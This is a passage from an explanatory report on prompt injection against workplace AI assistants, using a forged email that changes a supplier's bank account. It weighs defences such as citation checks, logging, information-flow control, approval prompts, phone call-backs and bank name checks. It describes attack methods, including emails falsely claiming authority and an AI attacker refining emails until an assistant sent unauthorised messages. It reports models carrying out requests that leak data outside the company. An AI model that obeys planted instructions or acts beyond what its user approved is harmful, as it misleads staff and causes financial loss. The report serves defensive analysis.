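| 4417 | Contract, two years old | Supplier and purchasing department | Internal file | Payment clause |
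| 4417 | Invoice, March | Supplier's usual address | External | Payment details |
| 9082 | Email, this morning | New address | External | "Our bank details have changed" |

Mail servers can check the sender's address using DMARC, a standard that lets a domain's owner specify how others should treat messages that fail authentication. A pass shows that the message came through the supplier's domain, but not who was using the mailbox. The origin column would expose an outsider posing as a colleague, but it would show nothing unusual about Eve. The date is ambiguous, because a forged notice of a change of bank and a genuine one would both look recent.

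The panel is most useful for showing where its rows disagree. Software should build it from the list of search results, not the model's reply. Otherwise an email that causes the model to leave out the contract would also remove the contract from the panel. The panel can show a conflict only if the search returned both numbers. A clerk who sees a conflict for every supplier with an old invoice will also learn to ignore these conflicts.

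The panel should also attribute quoted text to whoever sent the message containing it. In experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, many successful attacks relied on emails that falsely attributed permission to the user, which the assistant treated as the user's own. A panel that showed an outside sender for the whole email would contradict the false attribution, but this would help only if the clerk read the panel.

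### Testing whether a passage supports a claim

A program can do part of the comparison. Automated support checking usually starts by splitting an answer into separate claims. For example, "Invoices are payable within 30 days to the account ending in 9082" becomes one claim about the payment term and another about the account. The program then pairs each claim with the cited passage, and a language model classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it.

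If the assistant cites the genuine contract for 9082, the checker should find that the contract supports the 30-day term and contradicts the account number. The account number would then lose the citation that made Zenity's demonstration so convincing. The checker doesn't need a language model to verify a number, since it can search the passage for the digits.

If the assistant cites the forged email, the checker approves the answer because both give an account number ending in 9082. The checker only compares the two texts and doesn't confirm the number with the supplier or the bank. A clearly worded lie may even score better than an honest contract that refers the reader to a schedule at the back. Clerks who see a green tick beside the number could trust it more than they would without the checker.

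Comparing the claim with every retrieved passage, instead of only the cited one, would fix some of this. The checker would then find that the contract contradicts 9082, and the assistant could report the conflict. An answer with four claims and five passages needs 20 comparisons instead of four, which adds cost and delay. The checker would also flag a conflict when a supplier really had changed banks. If the checker is a language model, planted text could influence its result, which is another reason to compare digits with an ordinary program.

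### Tracing an answer afterwards

Suppose the clerk pays $40,000 into 9082, and the supplier asks two weeks later where its money is. An investigator needs to know which answer she saw and what the model had read before writing it. The citation alone may not be enough, since it could be borrowed.

A useful log would record the question, every item the search returned, the version of each item at that moment, the reply and any action that followed. Searching the log for 9082 leads to the morning's email. Searching again for that email shows which other clerks' answers drew on it, so the company can stop the resulting payments. The log needs the version because an insider can edit a file after the assistant has used it, and a link to Eve's memo would open only the current text.

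Systems with information-flow control can also record the reasons for their decisions. Microsoft says that FIDES records the labels and policy decisions for each call, so an investigator could see, for example, that the assistant trusted an email because someone had forgotten to label the mailbox. Labels could also help to trace copied errors. If the untrusted label stayed attached when Bob copied Eve's false figures into his planning document, it would show the next reader's assistant that the figures needed checking, but the label would be lost if Bob retyped them.

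Logging can't stop the first payment, and a full log is itself a target because it gathers questions and passages from mail, contracts and salary files in one place. The company has to restrict who may read the log and decide how long to keep it. If entries are deleted after a week, they can't help investigate a fraud that takes two weeks to surface.

### Can anyone eliminate injection?

All the defences so far have gaps, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some gap will always remain. They reject the usual view that injection means instructions hidden in data. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. A false claim of approval is harmful, but a system that ignores all such claims will also ignore the real approvals it needs.

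They borrow from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the conditions under which it is shared. An attacker can lie about any of these or, without lying about them, argue that the action would serve the user, for example because an important client is waiting.

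The formal version compares two situations. In one, the supplier has changed banks and sends a notice. In the other, a thief in the supplier's mailbox sends exactly the same notice. If the assistant has no further evidence, it must treat them alike. Let $p$ be the probability that it acts on the notice:

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts on the forgery}}+\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{blocks the genuine change}}=1$$

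At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. An assistant will pay the thief if it always acts and ignore the supplier if it never does.

The algebra is hard to dispute, but it only applies if two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the theorem doesn't prove they exist in every workplace, and that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. Their broader argument is informal and supports the "may" in their title better than the "always". They argue that attackers can invent an endless variety of situations, that each method of verification covers only some of them, and that assistants with more independence will meet more of the rest.

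Their experiments show how easily the ambiguity arises. They ran two of Meta's injection detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed an authority. The detectors did little better than chance. This is weak evidence against them, because nothing in an email shows whether the permission it claims is real, and Meta built them to find something else. In another test, an AI attacker revised its emails in response to feedback to get Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, whereas the original emails had succeeded in fewer than 1%. The attacker knew the assistant's instructions, which told the assistant to act without asking the user, so a more cautious product might have done better.

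A clear rule made some of these errors less common. In 100 further scenarios, an internal colleague's email contained one request that the assistant was allowed to carry out and another that would send information outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrongly carried out the second in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user added a rule that outside messages needed her approval, the rates fell to 12% and zero. The rule worked because the assistant no longer had to guess what she would want.

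Supporters of information-flow control have a stronger reply, which is that a ban on untrusted data influencing consequential actions "closes off prompt injection", as Microsoft puts it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the ban sets $p$ to zero for every such action, which stops the thief's payment but also blocks the supplier's genuine change. The banking tasks that FIDES could no longer complete are the loss of function that the theorem predicts. The ban does not cover the assistant's answers unless the company counts them as actions, so false statements can still reach the clerk.

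The theorem also doesn't imply that the two errors are equally bad. If acting on a forged notice of new bank details loses $40,000 and delaying a genuine one costs $50 in staff time, blocking such notices is cheaper when more than about one in 800 is forged. A company can accept that its assistant will sometimes delay genuine changes to bank details, and let it act more freely on meeting times, where mistakes do little harm.

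Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend a system that checks claims against facts from outside the conversation. For a change of bank details, that means asking the supplier instead of searching the mailbox again.

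## Confirming payments outside the assistant

Checking with the supplier is a long-standing defence against business email compromise (BEC), in which a criminal uses a false or hijacked business message to get staff to send him money or data. He may break into a supplier's mailbox, imitate its address or pose as the chief executive. A planted answer extends this fraud by putting the criminal's account number in a reply from the clerk's own assistant, and she may never see the message it came from.

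### What the fraud already costs

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses rose 10% from 2024, and only investment fraud cost victims more. BEC accounted for 2.5% of all complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre but nearly 15% of the money lost.

British figures are smaller and have been falling. In invoice and mandate scams, a victim tries to pay a genuine supplier and a criminal redirects the money. UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that businesses lost £28.0 million in 1,217 such cases in 2025, down from £43.6 million in 2020. They lost another £4.8 million to criminals posing as their own chief executives or other senior staff. The two countries' totals aren't directly comparable, because the FBI counts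 complaints from victims and UK Finance counts cases that banks have identified.

It is unclear whether a planted answer caused any of these losses. The FBI labelled 135 of the BEC complaints, with losses of $30.3 million, as related to AI. But the label means only that the complaint mentioned AI, and the bureau's examples are of criminals using chatbots to write convincing emails or software to clone a voice. Neither organisation has a category for false answers from the victim's own assistant. A clerk who paid the account ending in 9082 because her assistant gave her that number would probably report a forged email, if she ever found it, and her case would be counted as ordinary BEC.

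In a sample of British fraud cases that UK Finance analysed, banks couldn't say where the fraud had started for 24% of the money lost in 2025. These statistics therefore don't show whether anyone has stolen money through a planted answer. Zenity Labs and Barracuda staged the transfers in their demonstrations.

### From the notice to settlement

Several people handle a change of bank details before any money moves, and the assistant can be involved at most steps. Suppose a forged notice of new bank details arrives while a clerk has a $40,000 invoice to pay.

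| Step | What happens | How a planted answer can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An email says that the supplier now uses the account ending in 9082 | The email is the planted content |
| Lookup | The clerk asks the assistant for the supplier's bank details | The assistant answers 9082 |
| Register | Somebody replaces 4417 with 9082 in the supplier register | The false number becomes the company's official record |
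| Payment request | The clerk prepares the $40,000 payment | The assistant fills in the form |
| Approval | A manager reviews the payment | The manager asks the assistant about the change and gets the same answer |
| Bank check | The bank compares the payee's name with the account | The name may also come from the forged notice |
| Settlement | The bank sends the money | The false answer has done its work, and the time for a recall is running out |

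The error does the most damage in the register. A false number in one payment form costs the company one payment, but a false number in the register also redirects later payments, even if nobody consults the assistant again. 9082 would then pass later checks against the register. The company should therefore confirm the change before anyone edits the register, even if no payment is due for a month.

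### Approval prompts and habit

If the assistant can make payments, the simplest control is a prompt requiring the clerk to approve each one. Zenity Labs recommended in 2024 that developers require the user's consent for sensitive functions. A prompt stops the assistant from paying on its own, but the clerk still has to notice if an account number is false.

Measurements from programming suggest that an employee asked to approve a payment inside the assistant would often miss a fraudulent one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, approve 97% of its permission prompts. The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

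Anthropic also reports better evidence from a controlled test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a programming task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

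Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and describes people who gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The fall from 17% to 5% fits that account, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked faster. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The company published the results to justify a change to its own product, which now sends most of these decisions to an automated check.

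Users also turn permission prompts off. In Claude Code, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer. A company that relies on payment prompts should therefore decide whether its clerks may disable them.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with a 3% rejection rate for permission prompts. Many of them may have wanted different work done rather than noticed any danger. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a proposal that gives them something to disagree with.

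This is a reason to make payment prompts rare and to have them show what has changed. "Pay $40,000 to the account ending in 9082?" gives the clerk nothing to compare the account with. A better prompt would add that the last 14 payments to this supplier went to the account ending in 4417. As with the panel of search results, ordinary software should write the prompt from its own records, without input from the assistant.

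### The register and the telephone

The payment software can also compare the account number with the supplier register before it shows anyone a prompt. This check is exact, uses almost no resources, and doesn't depend on the clerk's attention. It would stop a payment to 9082 while the register lists 4417.

It would also stop the first payment after every genuine change of bank, because a mismatch doesn't show which account number is right. Someone has to find out through an out-of-band check, which uses a channel the suspect message could not have influenced. This is usually a phone call to the supplier on a number already on file.

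A clerk who calls a supplier to confirm a change of account number needs a phone number that was on record before the notice of the change arrived. If she asks her assistant for the number, the search may return the one in the forged email's signature, and the person who answers will confirm the change. A phone number or contact name from the assistant is no more independent than the account number. She could use the signed contract or a register entry that predates the email, provided that she opens the record herself.

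She also has to place the call herself. The FBI notes that BEC criminals compromise phone numbers and virtual meeting applications as well as mailboxes, and that they can use cloned voices to request payments. A familiar voice on an incoming call is therefore weak evidence of who is calling. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* similarly advises the British public to hang up on callers who claim to be from their bank and ask for money, and to contact the organisation through its public details.

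When the supplier answers, the clerk should ask its staff to read out the account number. If she instead reads out 9082 and asks whether it is correct, a busy employee may say yes without checking.

Replying to the original email is not a reliable way to confirm a payment, even when the reply goes to the right address. In Barracuda's simulation, the testers controlled the chief executive's mailbox and set up a rule that forwarded the finance team's replies to the testers and hid them from him. The testers could then have answered any questions in his name.

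Call-backs have weak points. The number on file may be out of date, or a thief may have had it changed months earlier by sending a harmless-looking note about a new office. Changes to contact details therefore need the same confirmation as changes to bank details. The clerk may also fail to reach anyone before a Friday deadline and decide to pay anyway. The national fraud figures count only losses, so they can't show how often a call prevents a theft.

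### Two approvers and one answer

Many companies require a second person to approve large payments. How much this helps depends on what that person looks at. Suppose a clerk and her manager would each catch 30% of frauds. If their mistakes are unrelated, $0.7\times0.7$, or 49%, of frauds get past both. If both rely on the same answer from the assistant, they miss the same frauds, and 70% get through, just as they would with only one approver.

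Most real pairs fall somewhere between. If each approver catches a share $c$ of frauds, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=(1-c)^2+\rho\,c\,(1-c)$$

If two approvers each catch 30% of frauds ($c=0.3$), together they miss 49% when their misses are uncorrelated ($\rho=0$), about 60% when $\rho=0.5$ and 70% when their misses are perfectly correlated ($\rho=1$). More signatures don't help in the last case, so ten managers who all read the same false answer would still miss 70% of the frauds. One clerk and an independent phone call that catches 90% would together miss only 7%.

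The approvers can end up relying on the assistant without consulting it themselves. The clerk might write "bank details confirmed" on the request after checking them only with the assistant, and the manager might take this to mean that she called the supplier. A more useful note would say what number she dialled, where she got it, when she called and who answered. For a large payment, the manager could also call the supplier himself.

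A second approver who rarely catches anything adds little protection, even if his mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. In Anthropic's experiment, the company ran its automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers missed 910 and the software missed 116. Both missed 110, compared with about 100 if their mistakes had been unrelated, so the two were close to independent. But the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the software missed.

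### The bank's name check

Before a payment leaves, the bank can compare the payee's name with the name on the account. Britain calls this service Confirmation of Payee, and the EU calls its version Verification of Payee. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the European check. When the payer starts a transfer, her bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account belong together. The payee's bank replies with a match, a close match, no match, or a notice that verification isn't possible. After a close match, the payer also sees the name registered for the account.

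When the clerk types the supplier's name and the account number ending in 9082, the bank that holds the account looks up who opened it. No email in the clerk's mailbox can alter that record, so if the thief opened the account under another name, the clerk should see "no match".

But the check tests only whether the name and account number match. If the forged notice also says that the supplier now collects its payments through a company with a different name, the clerk will type that name and get a match. The thief may also have opened an account for a company whose name resembles the supplier's. The check is most useful if the clerk takes the name from the old contract and also confirms any request to use a different one.

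Both schemes cover many payments. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, the British check covers over 99% of Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, and the more than 320 organisations that offer it run over two million checks a day. Kirchmann explains in *Verification of Payee*, an article for the Euro Banking Association, that eurozone providers have had to verify payees since 9 October 2025. The European Payments Council's *2025* (2026) reports more than 2,700 participants in its scheme. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, processed 57.4 million requests through its own service between October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

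The effect on fraud is much less certain. The Payment Systems Regulator calls its scheme a significant success in preventing fraud but doesn't estimate how much fraud it has prevented. The regulator's earlier review, as reported by the trade publication Vixio, found that the check had reduced accidentally misdirected payments and kept scams from rising even more, but would not be enough by itself.

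British businesses' losses to invoice scams fell by 36% between 2020 and 2025, while the Confirmation of Payee check was spreading to more banks. The check may have helped, but banks also strengthened other controls during that period. In an independent evaluation, the consultancy Frontier Economics found a further fall in scams after October 2024, but it was assessing rules on reimbursing victims and listed Confirmation of Payee as outside the evaluation's scope.

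False alarms also limit the check's usefulness. *Verification of Payee*, published by the French investment bank Natixis CIB, cites about 180 million French checks in the first month, 80% of which gave a match or a partial match. The other 20% would include payments where no verification was possible and honest payees whose trading name differs from the name on the account.

A rough calculation shows what this does to a warning. Let $f$ be the share of payments that are fraudulent, and suppose that 90% of fraudulent payments and 20% of honest ones fail to match. Then

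$$P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{no match})=\frac{0.9f}{0.9f+0.2(1-f)}$$

If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, only about one warning in 2,200 involves a fraud, and a clerk could easily learn to click past the warnings, as the programmers did with their prompts. If one notice of new bank details in 50 is forged, about one in 12 of the warnings that follow such notices involves a fraud. So a company could reasonably let staff use their judgement on ordinary mismatches but forbid payment when a mismatch follows a change of account.

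Natixis CIB also observed that the checks had little effect on the number of transfers in the first weeks. Banks had feared that alarming messages would make customers abandon payments. The steady volume is good for commerce, but it may also mean that many people saw a warning and paid anyway.

The scheme also currently leaves out some countries, so it would not reach the Swiss account in the Black Hat demonstration. The European Payments Council's *EPC update on payment schemes and VOP deployment* (2026) lists proposals to extend the scheme to payments in other currencies within the European Economic Area and to countries outside the area that use the same payment system. The new version would take effect in November 2027.

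### Holding the first payment

A company can also hold the first payment to any new account for a day or two, which gives the supplier time to return a missed call and the clerk time to ask why the notice was so urgent. The hold works best if the company uses it to write to the supplier's old postal address or call a second contact. By itself, the hold only postpones the loss, because a supplier that starts asking about its money after two weeks won't discover the fraud before the hold ends.

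The main reason to wait is that cancelling a payment is far easier than recovering one. The FBI runs a recovery team that asks banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 it acted in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. These figures include other kinds of fraud besides BEC, and they cover only incidents that victims reported in time for the team to act. The frozen money may not have been returned to the victims.

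In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million to BEC. The FBI's team found that the money had gone to an account it had already flagged in March, when a Missouri home buyer received false instructions to wire $1.3 million to it. Because of that earlier case, the receiving bank alerted the sending bank, which recalled the $6 million. The city would have had less help recovering the money if the thief had used a new account.

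### Who bears the loss

If the clerk sends the $40,000 to account 9082 and nobody recovers it, her employer has lost the money and the supplier is still unpaid. Whether anyone else must share the loss depends on the country and the type of customer.

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, explains that the firm receiving the money pays half of the reimbursement. Reimbursement is limited to £85,000 per claim. Victims must also meet a standard of caution, which includes taking relevant warnings into account and reporting the fraud promptly. A customer who ignored a "no match" message could therefore have a weaker claim.

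These rules protect individuals, micro-businesses and charities, and cover only payments between UK accounts. A company of 300 people doesn't qualify. It can ask its bank to trace the money or refund it voluntarily, but it has no right to a refund under these rules.

According to UK Finance, personal customers recovered 71% of the money they lost to invoice and mandate scams in 2025 (£9.4 million of £13.3 million), but non-personal customers, mostly businesses, recovered 38% (£10.6 million of £28.0 million). Non-personal customers recovered only 23% when the criminal posed as a chief executive or other senior official.

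Liability appears to change how banks behave. Frontier Economics found that the value of scams sent over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, in the year after the reimbursement rules took effect. It fell most at firms where fraud had been most common. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and compliance. But the rules applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison, and some criminals may have moved to frauds that the rules don't cover.

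The British rules divide the cost between the two payment firms, so receiving banks now have a financial reason to look for thieves among their own customers. The company that supplied the assistant bears no share, so the rules give it no similar reason to prevent a false account number.

### When confirmation pays for itself

For a company that bears its own losses, the question is how many changes of bank details it should confirm. The break-even rule for opening a cited source applies here too, with $p$ now the share of notices that are forged and $d$ the chance that confirmation exposes one. The only addition is $r$, the share of the payment that the company would recover anyway. Confirmation is worthwhile when

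$$p\,d\,L\,(1-r)>C$$

Suppose that a call, a record of it and a second person's time cost $50 in total, and that the procedure catches 90% of forged notices. If the payment is $40,000 and the company would otherwise recover 38% of it, the rate for British businesses, confirmation saves money when more than about one notice in 450 is forged. A company with 200 notices a year would spend $10,000 on confirmation, and would save money overall if it faced more than one attempted fraud every two years or so. The break-even rate would be lower if one false entry in the register would have redirected several invoices.

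The delay is usually a smaller expense. At 8% annual interest, waiting two days for $40,000 costs the supplier about $18. The delay could cost the buyer more if the buyer misses an early-payment discount or a supplier stops a delivery. Frontier Economics found that stronger bank controls in Britain had made some payments slower or more awkward, but it found limited evidence of serious harm to businesses.

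Applying the same procedure to every invoice would cost $750,000 a year, at $50 for each of 15,000 payments, and most calls would be about accounts that staff had already paid many times. After fifty calls in a week, staff might listen no more carefully than the testers read their prompts. It would be better for staff to call only about new suppliers and changed details, and for software to compare the other payments with the register.
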